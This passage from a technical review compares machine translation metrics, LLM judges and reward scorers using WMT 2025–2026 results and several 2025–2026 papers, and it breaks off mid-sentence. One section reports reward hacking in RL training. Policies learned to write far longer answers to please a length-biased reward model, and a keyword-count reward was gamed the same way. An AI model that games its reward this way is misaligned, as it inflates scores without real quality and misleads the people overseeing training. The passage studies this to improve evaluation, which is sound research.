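| COMET-22 | trained metric | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25-QE | trained metric | no | 0.681 | 0.524 | 0.747 |
| COMETKiwi | trained metric | no | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.551 |

GPT-4.1 led at system level and YiSi-1 at segment level. The metrics that did best, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, were not trained on ratings, and chrF doesn't use a neural network. COMET-22 and MetricX-25, which were trained on years of WMT ratings, ranked below all three at both levels, so YiSi-1's lead doesn't show an advantage for small networks trained to score translations.

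Lavie and colleagues were surprised by this and suggest several possible causes, including harder and longer texts, fewer segments per language pair, and a wider range of languages and of translation quality. *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) found that metrics' accuracy did not seem to fall as paragraphs grew longer, and at segment level it rose. This is evidence against length as the cause, even though COMET-22 learned from single sentences. The choice of SPA isn't the cause. With plain pairwise accuracy, YiSi-1 gets 0.795 and COMET-22 gets 0.701, almost the same as with SPA.

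TASER was entered in two versions that use the same model, one with a reference and one without. The reference-based version was ahead by 0.013 at system level and 0.050 at segment level. It was also ahead on English–Italian and English–Maasai, by 0.028 and 0.035, even though no references were available for those pairs. The two versions must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps in their prompts. The reference may explain only a small part of the segment-level gap, though two language pairs are too few to say how small.

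A reference matters more for the other kinds of scorer. MetricX-25 scored 0.046 higher at system level with a reference, and YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore can't run without one. On the two language pairs without references, GEMBA-v2 led at system level with 0.764, while COMETKiwi got 0.517.

### Why judges did badly on single translations

The judges' segment-level accuracy figures look too low to be a fair measure of their ability. Sentinel-src, one of two dummy scorers the organisers included, reads only the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. Because it ties every pair, its accuracy of 0.193 should be the share of pairs that people tied. A scorer that ranked translations at random, with no ties, would get half of the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. Claude 4 got 0.352, but it was among the best at ranking systems, so it is very unlikely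 to be worse than random at telling good translations from bad.

Ties would explain this. LLM judges tend to use a few round numbers, and tie calibration can turn a small difference into a tie but can't break a tie that is already there. Suppose a judge ties on 60% of pairs, regardless of whether people do, and orders 80% of the other pairs correctly. Its accuracy is

$$0.60\times0.193+0.40\times0.807\times0.80=0.37$$

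A metric that never ties and orders 67% of pairs correctly gets $0.807\times0.67=0.54$. The judge is right more often on the pairs it doesn't tie, but the metric scores far higher.

The other dummy scorer, Sentinel-cand, reads only the translation, not the source. It got 0.494, slightly more than GPT-4.1 and more than any of the other 11 LLMs the organisers prompted. The measure probably penalises the LLMs' coarse scores. GEMBA-v2, which uses a smaller model than GPT-4.1, scored 0.038 lower than GPT-4.1 at system level but 0.044 higher at segment level, so a judge's procedure can matter more than its model here.

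Ties can't explain why YiSi-1 beat COMET-22, because both produce finely graded scores. The difference was only about two points at segment level but eight at system level, and most of that gap has another explanation.

### Systems tuned on a metric

Many developers use a metric to improve their translation system. They may reward the system for high scores during training, or generate several translations and keep the one with the highest score. A related method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, keeps the translation most similar to all the others, as measured by a metric. Evaluating the system with the same metric will then overstate the quality of its output.

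This effect can be large even with a decent metric. Suppose each translation's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen translation scores about $2.18\sigma$ above average. Half of that is error, so the measured gain is twice the real improvement of $1.09\sigma$.

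When Lavie and colleagues kept only the systems that were unlikely to have used a metric in this way, mostly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770. YiSi-1 hardly changed, and its lead over COMET-22 shrank from 0.082 to 0.019, so tuning seems to account for about three quarters of the gap. This estimate is rough because removing systems also changes how hard the rest are to rank. A few small LLM judges did up to 0.09 worse on the reduced set, though presumably nobody had tuned on them.

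Switching to a different trained metric may not solve the problem. Sentinel-cand improved by 0.112, more than any version of COMET, although a developer would have little reason to tune on a dummy scorer. It uses the same pretrained network as COMET-22 and also learned from WMT ratings, so it probably makes many of the same errors. Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. The organisers of the translation contest acknowledge in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking may favour systems that re-rank their output, and say that the human ranking will replace it.

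### Poor references

Annotators rated the references along with the systems' output, without treating them as correct. The reference was alone in first place in five language pairs, but ranked between 9th and 13th out of 19 to 21 competitors in English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German. When the reference is weak, as with the poor reference summaries in SummEval, a translation can lose marks for being better than it.

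Lavie and colleagues compared each scorer's SPA on the two groups of languages:

| Scorer | Change in SPA from good references to poor ones |
|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | −0.163 |
| chrF | −0.152 |
| BERTScore | −0.148 |
| COMET-22 | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 (no reference) | −0.030 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (no reference) | +0.178 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (no reference) | +0.199 |

Lexical and embedding metrics lost about 0.15. COMET-22 lost much less, perhaps because it also reads the source.

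The groups contain different languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reference quality. Llama 3.1 8B judged without references, so its gain of 0.199 must come from something else. Small LLMs probably handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian or Icelandic, which are in the group with good references. GPT-4.1 handles all of these languages fairly well, which makes it a better baseline. Its change was −0.030, and the three metrics lost about 0.12 more than that.

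This also qualifies the good average results of YiSi-1 and chrF, which depend on professional translators writing good references from scratch. Such references are expensive, and as translation systems improve, it gets harder to find references better than their output.

### Translations in the wrong language

Some systems translated into the wrong language or script. They often wrote Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic, and some used the Latin alphabet when asked for Serbian in Cyrillic. Some of the Bhojpuri output mixed languages. These systems had passed an automatic filter before people saw their output.

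Lavie and colleagues tested whether scorers could pick out catastrophic translations, defined as those that people scored below 10 out of 100. They used the best threshold for each scorer. The table shows F1 as a percentage, which combines the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that the scorer flagged.

| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
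|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| TASER-Ref | 77 | 50 | 56 |
| YiSi-1 | 79 | 43 | 47 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| Sentinel-src (sees only the source) | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The Arabic scores are nearly uninformative. If a share $p$ of translations is catastrophic, flagging every translation gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. Sentinel-src can't distinguish between translations, so its 76% probably comes from flagging all of them, which would imply that about 60% of the Arabic translations were catastrophic. Claude 4 and TASER scored one point higher. Educated Arabic speakers can read the standard language, so a scorer that checks only meaning would find little wrong with these translations. The annotators, however, evidently treated the wrong variety as a complete failure.

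On Serbian, the two strongest general-purpose LLMs did much better than every metric in the table but worse than the second annotator. On Estonian, Icelandic and Russian, where the failures were more ordinary, the best scorers did about as well as the second annotator or better. It is therefore probably worth running a cheap, separate program to check the language and script before relying on any of these scorers.

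### The 2026 results

The 2026 figures below come from *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models by Tencent's Hunyuan team. The report takes them from the official findings by Lavie and others, and adds results for Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, which lists a translation's errors by type and severity before scoring it from 0 to 100. The averages cover the eight language pairs, out of 21, that the organisers had marked as high priority for participants who could not score them all.

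| Scorer | Type | Uses the reference | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric with Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | no | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | no | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | no | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | trained metric | yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | lexical metric | yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | trained metric | yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
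| gemba-poly with Llama 3.3 70B | LLM judge | no | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | embedding metric | yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi | trained metric | no | 0.426 | 0.724 |

LLM judges now led at both segment and system level, and the best were far ahead at segment level. Tencent's rubric scored almost the same as a plain prompt for the same model, 0.008 higher at segment level and 0.004 lower at system level. The LLM judge gemba-poly was behind both COMET-22 and chrF at segment level and slightly behind chrF at system level, although *Hy-MT3* says that all the LLM-based evaluators clearly outperform conventional metrics.

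However, a judge's quality may not depend on its size. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page gives the official findings the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, likewise reports that open-weight LLMs with fewer than 30 billion parameters outperform traditional neural metrics at system level when prompted to list errors, correct them and give a score.

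LLM judges led at system level in both years, so the results reversed only for single translations. chrF also ranked systems better than COMET-22 in both years. *Hy-MT3* gives no figure for YiSi-1, the segment-level winner of 2025, although the organisers had planned to run it.

### What changed between the two years

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language pairs in the averages | 14 | 8 |
| References | written from scratch by professionals | post-edited machine translation, or chosen automatically |
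| Human ratings | mostly ESA | contrastive ESA, with three translations on screen |
| Segment-level measure | tie-calibrated accuracy | Pairwise Difference Pearson |
| Leading plain judge | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |

The old metrics chrF, COMET-22 and COMETKiwi help separate these changes because they are fixed programs. Between 2025 and 2026, SPA rose by 0.10 for chrF, 0.15 for COMET-22 and 0.20 for COMETKiwi, and only a change in the test can explain this. The best official judge's SPA rose by only 0.075, so the cheap metrics came closer to it at system level. Its lead fell from 0.060 to 0.034 over chrF, and from 0.140 to 0.062 over COMET-22. Newer judges are probably better than GPT-4.1, but we can't tell from these figures.

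The choice of languages may be part of the reason. Four of the eight priority pairs in 2026, including English–Northern Sámi and Czech–Vietnamese, were not in the 2025 test (WMT, 2026). Three of the other four, English–Arabic, English–Estonian and English–Icelandic, were in the group on which chrF did well in 2025. But the references for these pairs were of a different kind in 2026. According to the task description (WMT, 2026), any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or that a selection process had picked. A corrected machine translation keeps much of the original's wording, so using it as a reference could favour systems that resemble the one that produced the original.

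The human ratings also changed. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) introduced the new method, in which an annotator sees several translations of the same text at once. Because the same person judges them together, the differences between their scores should be more consistent. Garland and Berger (2026) point out in *Pterodactyl* that entrants had no extensive data of this kind to tune on. A prompted judge may adapt to the new ratings better than a metric trained on older ones, though nobody has isolated that effect here.

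The new segment-level measure is probably the most important change. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which takes every pair of translations of the same segment and correlates the differences in human score, $d^h$, with the differences in the scorer's score, $d^m$. If each pair counts in both directions, the differences average zero and the correlation is simply

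$$\mathrm{PDP}=\frac{\sum d^h d^m}{\sqrt{\sum (d^h)^2\,\sum (d^m)^2}}$$

A pair with a large difference in quality has much more influence than a pair of near equals. A tie is no longer an error in itself, because it just adds zero to the numerator. Take three translations of one segment, with invented scores:

| | Translation 1 | Translation 2 | Translation 3 | Accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
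| People | 95 | 90 | 30 | – | – |
| Judge | 90 | 90 | 40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Metric | 70 | 66 | 68 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The judge and the metric each get one of the three pairs wrong, and tie calibration wouldn't change that. The judge misses a 5-point difference between two good translations, while the metric scores a very bad translation above a good one. Accuracy counts these errors equally, but PDP penalizes the judge's error very little and the metric's heavily.

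PDP suits judges that give round numbers but detect serious errors, so it could have produced a reversal even if the judges and the data had stayed the same. It would also explain why BERTScore was slightly ahead of COMET-22 at segment level in 2025 and far behind it in 2026. COMET-22 learned from ratings how much an error matters, while BERTScore compares vectors without that information. Ties don't explain the change, because both metrics give fine-grained scores.

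That explanation is still a hypothesis. The switch to corrected machine translations as references could also have worsened BERTScore's results, and the 2026 judges may be much better at comparing translations. The 2025 data are public, so researchers could measure how much each change contributed by computing PDP for the 2025 scores or running the 2026 judges on the 2025 translations.

PDP is arguably the better measure for anyone who mainly wants to avoid bad translations. It is less informative than it seems about how well a scorer chooses between two good translations, because a scorer can get a high PDP just by identifying the very bad ones.

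### How much people disagree

The 2025 figures also lack a human ceiling. A second person rated the translations in most language pairs, but these ratings arrived too late for a full comparison. Several 2026 studies suggest that the ceiling is low.

Tencent had ten annotators with degrees in English score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. If two people each scored one of two equally good translations, their scores would typically differ by $\sqrt2\times15.6\approx22$ points. Averaged over 500 segments, this difference would fall to about 1 point if the raters' errors were independent, so rankings of systems can still be reliable.

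Translation experts then revised the ten annotators' scores and averaged them into a gold standard. On average, the annotators put only 54.7% of translation pairs in the same order as this standard. TransRubric, here using DeepSeek and Qwen models, reached 59.9%, and the best annotator reached 61.3%. That is a difference of nine pairs out of 651, so TransRubric was about as good as the best annotator. This is fairly strong evidence for TransRubric, because the standard was based on the annotators' own scores, which should have favored them.

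*Hy-MT3* also argues that TransRubric is more stable than people, since its scores for a translation had a standard deviation of only 3.3 points over ten runs. But this compares ten runs of the same judge with ten different people. A fair comparison would ask one person to score the same translation ten times, or use ten different judges. Consistent scores can also be wrong, because a judge can repeat the same mistake on every run.

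Agreement is also low when annotators have to mark individual errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) analyses MQM ratings from 2023, with three annotators per segment. Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators was well below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing tentative conclusions. Replacing one annotator at a time with an LLM usually lowered agreement further. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash on Chinese–English, which agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

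Agreement was lower on minor errors than on major ones. For minor errors, the overlap between two people's annotations had an F1 of 0.33, and the overlap between a person's and an LLM's had an F1 of 0.12 to 0.17. For major errors, the figures were 0.45 and 0.31 to 0.43. People also rarely agreed on which segments were free of errors, with an F1 of 0.10. Almaghout and colleagues note that translation systems are now good enough that which one is better often depends on minor errors, where human labels are least consistent.

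*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that different ways of collecting ratings produce different rankings of the same systems, and that qualified annotators with enough time can distinguish between systems that otherwise look equal. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) used the same method, RATE, on 300 pairs of English–Russian translations from WMT. Three professional linguists marked the errors in each translation. The table compares other raters with these experts, in per cent.

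| Rater | Share of the expert's errors also found | Pairs put in the expert's order |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 46.8 | 75.3 |
| Non-translator with good English, seeing both translations | 39.3 | 68.0 |
| Non-translator with good English, seeing one at a time | 31.8 | 65.0 |
| WMT's own annotators | 12.3 | 42.7 |
| ORBIT-MC, which combines three LLMs | 60.3 | 69.3 |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.4 | 24.6 | 58.7 |
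| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3 | 58.3 |

Popov and colleagues' judge, ORBIT-MC, found more of the errors that experts had marked than another expert did, at about a twentieth of the cost of experts. It ranked translations slightly better than the non-translators did, but was still 6 points behind an expert. With 300 pairs, the standard error of each ranking figure is nearly 3 points, so the apparent benefit of seeing both translations at once could be due to chance.

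The result for WMT's annotators is the most troubling, because WMT treats their ratings as correct. They found about one in eight of the errors that an expert marked. Their ranking figure, 42.7%, is below 50%, probably because two translations with no marked errors count as tied. This figure may understate how informative their ratings are, because WMT itself uses the slider score, which can differ between two translations even when the annotator has marked no errors in either. Still, if annotators miss most of the errors, a judge that finds them will disagree with the official ratings and score lower as a result.

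## Training rewards: PrefBERT and BLEUBERI

Developers also use scorers to train language models, and a scorer's cost and errors matter more in training than in evaluation. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes several answers to each prompt, the scorer gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This takes many more scores than evaluation, where a test on 1,000 prompts needs 1,000. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained on about 29,500 prompts with four answers to each, so one pass through the data takes about 118,000 scores.

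*Shaping Explanations* (2025) used a small encoder as the reward and describes the encoder as orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than an LLM judge. That may be true of the scoring alone, but scoring can be a small part of training. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed the training of a 3-billion-parameter model. One step took 122 seconds with random rewards or with BLEU, 129 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 132 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Replacing either the judge or the reward model with a free, instant scorer would have reduced the time per step by less than a tenth, though replacing the judge would also have saved its fees.

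Scoring takes a larger share of training time when each answer needs many judge calls. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge checked each rubric criterion separately, and its calls took up most of a 26-hour run even on a service chosen for speed. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the judge picks winners among the answers to a prompt. *RankBuffer* (2026) counts 21 comparisons for this method with a group of eight answers, while scoring each answer once takes eight calls.

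### From scores to advantages

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from 2024 that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains, it simplifies an older method in which a second network, the critic, predicts a baseline for the reward. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. If the policy writes $G$ answers to a prompt and they get rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

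$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the policy for moving far from a fixed reference model.

Here are two scorers' rewards for the same four answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
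|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer with a wide range | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Scorer with a narrow range | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Advantage, from either scorer | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The advantages are identical, so BERTScore's narrow range is not a problem in itself. But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies differences that are only noise. GRPO also depends on agreement among answers to the same prompt, which Landesberg found to be low. *RePO* (2025) points out that if all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This would happen often with a judge that gives mostly 4s.

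### PrefBERT: a small encoder trained on ratings

Li and colleagues wanted a reward that needed nearly as little compute as ROUGE but agreed more closely with people's ratings. Their scorer, PrefBERT, is a cross-encoder with 150 million parameters. They trained it on about 19,000 examples, each with a reference, an answer and a rating from 1 to 5. The examples came from MOCHA, a dataset for scoring reading comprehension, and from Prometheus, a project on training LLM judges. Li and colleagues describe the ratings as human, but the Prometheus project generated its ratings with GPT-4.

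PrefBERT takes the reference and the answer as input, without the question. Like BLEURT, it computes one number from the encoder's vector for this input, and like BERT-as-a-Judge, it converts that number to the range from 0 to 1. Training reduces the squared difference between this output and the rescaled rating $(s-1)/4$, where $s$ is the original rating, so a rating of 4 becomes 0.75. GRPO then uses PrefBERT's output as the reward.

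*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an early draft of the paper by Liang, Li and colleagues, compares two replies to a request for 66 words about a petition. The long reply has 688 words and a human rating of 1, and the short reply has 58 words and a rating of 4. PrefBERT scored the long reply 0.45 and the short one 0.82. The reward model preferred the long reply, by 0.37 to 0.22, and so did BERTScore, by 0.82 to 0.80. ROUGE-L gave the long reply 0.06 and the short one 0.08, which the draft counts as a failure to distinguish them, although ranking the short reply higher would have been the right order for GRPO.

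Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. The prompts came from three datasets. ELI5 has questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with users' replies as references. Alpaca has instructions answered by text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. LongForm pairs documents, mostly written by people, with instructions that LLMs wrote to fit them. Li and colleagues compared PrefBERT with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GRM-llama-3B, a reward model that has 20 times as many parameters and uses no reference. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the references.

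GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 with the reference in its prompt. Four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | GPT-4: mean rating | GPT-4: rated 4 or 5 | People: mean rating | People: rated 4 or 5 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 53% | 3.21 | 38% | 194 |
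| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 41% | 3.31 | 42% | 182 |
| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 48% | 3.23 | 41% | 180 |
| GRM-llama-3B reward | 3.99 | 72% | 2.55 | 32% | 710 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 71% | 3.36 | 51% | 258 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.59 | 14% | 1.93 | 13% | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the policies trained with PrefBERT and GRM-llama-3B about equally, but people rated the GRM-llama-3B policy below the untrained model. Its answers had grown to 710 words on average. By step 60 of training, it was already writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens, which added about ten hours to the run. The reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the policy learned to write them. The GPT-4 judge apparently had the same bias, even though its instructions asked for concise answers.

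PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L in human ratings is harder to measure. Its overall rating of 3.36 can't be an average of its ratings on the three datasets, which are all between 3.5 and 3.6. Its lead is 0.05 points using the reported overall ratings, but 0.35 using the average of the three datasets. The raters also ranked the answers, and the two were almost level, with estimated win rates of 17.4% and 17.1%. The model names were hidden, but 81% of the answers from the PrefBERT-trained policy used Markdown formatting, compared with 22% for ROUGE-L. The raters, who wrote the paper, may therefore have recognised their own model.

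One example in the PrefBERT paper suggests that PrefBERT rewards polish more than accuracy. Asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, the PrefBERT-trained policy described a technology entrepreneur, while the reference describes a film actor. The paper presents the policy's answer as the better one, for its depth and context.

Training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward made the policy worse, as judged by GPT-4. The smaller policy declined most, with its share of good answers falling from 39% to 9% with ROUGE-L and to 7% with BERTScore. The references, which were Reddit posts and old model answers, seem a better explanation than a weak training signal. Supervised fine-tuning on them was also very harmful, so a policy that moved closer to them was probably moving away from better answers of its own. Li and colleagues think the signal was too weak, because these rewards barely rose during training,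 but the rewards' small range can't be the reason, since GRPO rescales it.

### BLEUBERI: word overlap with strong references

If weak references were the problem, a lexical metric might do well with strong ones. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested this with BLEU, which compares runs of one to four words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the candidate's $n$-word runs that also occur in a reference, $c$ the candidate's length and $r$ the length of the closest reference. With the usual equal weights,

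$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\min\!\left(1,\,e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor penalises short answers. An answer half as long as the reference has its score multiplied by $e^{-1}=0.37$.

They first measured agreement with people on 889 Chatbot Arena comparisons, excluding ties, so that guessing would give 50%. LLMs wrote the references.

| Scorer | Agreement with the voter |
|---|---|
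| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5 0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

BLEU with five references came close to the reward models, although length alone achieved a good part of its success. Its gain over the length baseline was about three quarters of the larger reward model's gain. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU with one Claude reference, and averaging BLEU with a reward model beat either alone. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different.

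The source of the references seems to matter more than their number. Switching from the weakest reference writer to the strongest raised agreement by more than 11 points, while five references beat the best single one by about two points. The references came from much stronger models than the Arena answers did, which probably helped, but a frontier developer would have no stronger model to write references.

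Gemini's references did worse than Claude's, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Chang and colleagues suggest that unmatched word runs obscure the signal. The length penalty may explain the gap better, since BLEU doesn't count unmatched runs in the reference. At a ratio of 4.5, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.03, and making the answer 20% longer raises that multiplier to 0.06. This doubles the score whatever the answer contains, so BLEU becomes mostly a measure of length.

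Chang and colleagues trained on 5,000 of 50,000 prompts, choosing those on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The reference answers came with the data, and people wrote almost half of them. The model generated eight answers per prompt during training. GPT-4.1-mini graded the trained models on four instruction-following benchmarks, and the table gives the average scores.

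| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, brief fine-tuning) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

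BLEU works as a reward and nearly matches the reward model on two of the three policies. But supervised fine-tuning on the same references for the same number of steps does as well or better, and it needs neither sampling nor a scorer. Most of the training signal therefore seems to come from the references. BLEU may still have advantages that the averages don't show. On an automatic check of factual claims, the BLEU-trained Qwen 7B scored above the one-pass fine-tuned model on all three datasets, and above the version trained with the reward model on two.

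In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen 7B scored 45.3 when trained with the original references, 42.4 with Claude's and 41.9 with those of the small Llama 3.1 8B. It scored only 34.6 with Gemini's, almost the same as without training. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between how well scores based on a writer's references agreed with voters and the quality of the trained model. They call this moderately strong, but with only five writers it is very weak evidence. BERTScore with five references gave the same result as BLEU with five (44.2), so there is no sign here that an embedding metric makes a better reward.

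Two of the authors also compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained Qwen 7B on 120 prompts. One rated the BLEU version equal or better in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Both had a clear preference in 63 cases, so at least one recorded a tie in the other 57. The reward-model version therefore won 40% of the 240 judgements and the BLEU version at most 36%. These shares are close enough to support the paper's claim that the two models perform about equally well.

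### Judges as rewards in 2026

Two newer studies compare lexical metrics, reward models and judges. Jiang and colleagues used GRPO on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, served as the judge and checked answers against a rubric. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned each policy on references by DeepSeek-V3. The policy then wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts and compared every pair itself, making 600,000 comparisons. Finally, the researchers trained it on the best and worst answer to each prompt with direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method than GRPO.

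The first two columns show averages over Jiang and colleagues' five benchmarks, and the last two show averages over Shi and colleagues' two benchmarks, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B (DPO) | Qwen2.5 7B (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on references | 27 | 36 | 48 | 53 |
| BLEU (first two) or ROUGE (last two) | 24 | 32 | 54 | 59 |
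| BERTScore | – | – | 56 | 60 |
| Reward model | 29 | 37 | 66 | 70 |
| Judge with rubric | 28 | 37 | – | – |
| Judge without reference | – | – | 61 | 68 |
| Judge with reference | – | – | 66 | 72 |

Judges were clearly better rewards than lexical or embedding metrics in both studies, and about as good as reward models. BLEU did worse here than in BLEUBERI, falling below supervised fine-tuning. The choice of prompts may partly explain this. In BLEUBERI's tests, Qwen 7B reached 45.3 with 1,000 hard prompts and 40.7 with 1,000 random ones.

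LLM judges graded most of these benchmarks, so a policy trained by a judge may have an advantage because the judges give high scores to the same kinds of answers. IFEval avoids this problem by using programs to check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit. On IFEval, Jiang and colleagues' smaller policy scored 29% when trained with BLEU, 32% with supervised fine-tuning, 33% with the reward model and 35% with the rubric judge. Similar scoring by the judges therefore doesn't fully explain the rubric judge's lead over BLEU.

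The choice of references can matter more than the choice of scorer. When Shi and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3's references with GPT-4o-mini's, the AlpacaEval score of the Llama policy trained with the reference-guided judge fell from 73 to 44. Keeping DeepSeek-V3's references but replacing the judge with ROUGE lowered the score only to 56. On Arena-Hard, the other benchmark, switching to GPT-4o-mini's references made almost no difference. DeepSeek-V3's references cost about $40 for all 60,000 prompts.

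A small judge can be useful as a reward. On all four benchmarks in *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that judged its own answers scored within 1.5 points of one trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge. BERTScore failed as a reward on a more specialised task in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations. Training on BERTScore slightly reduced how much of the source text's content the reconstructions kept. Training on a judge's scores preserved much more of it, even though BERTScore fell.

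### How policies exploit a scorer

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality one actually wants, $B$ is the judge's combined bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The policy can increase its reward by writing answers with more of whatever $B$ favours. In evaluation, a preference for long answers distorts the scores of answers that already exist. In training, it produces longer answers, as with GRM-llama-3B. Translation systems tuned on a metric have the same problem.

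Scorers that need little compute are just as vulnerable to this. Jiang and colleagues' own reward, which gave the best results in their study (31 and 40 in the first two columns above), takes keywords from the reference and checks that they appear in the answer in the same order. Small programs also check length and format. The keyword score is divided by the length of the longer keyword sequence, so repeating keywords doesn't raise it. When they replaced this score with a simple count of the keywords present, the policy wrote very long answers that included more keywords, and the smaller model's average fell from 31 to 18.

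BLEU is harder to exploit in this way because padding lowers the share of matching word runs and BLEU penalizes short answers. Chang and colleagues found no obvious exploitation, though they trained for only 1,250 steps. The BLEU-trained Qwen 3B started 52% of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so BLEU can hardly have rewarded it. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a habit latent in the pretrained model.

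A better judge helps, but it can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with one judge and graded them with a panel of three frontier judges from different model families. Stronger training judges still gave some undeserved credit, but much less. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges using it preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model.

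## What scoring costs: a worked comparison

Suppose a developer has a million answers to score, and scoring each one takes 500 input tokens, covering the instructions, question, reference and answer. That could be 20 systems each answering 50,000 questions, or about eight passes through PrefBERT's training prompts with four answers to each. The total cost depends on the size of the scorer and the number of input and output tokens, but also on references, labels and checks that the price per call doesn't include.

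### Counting operations

A network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token it processes, so

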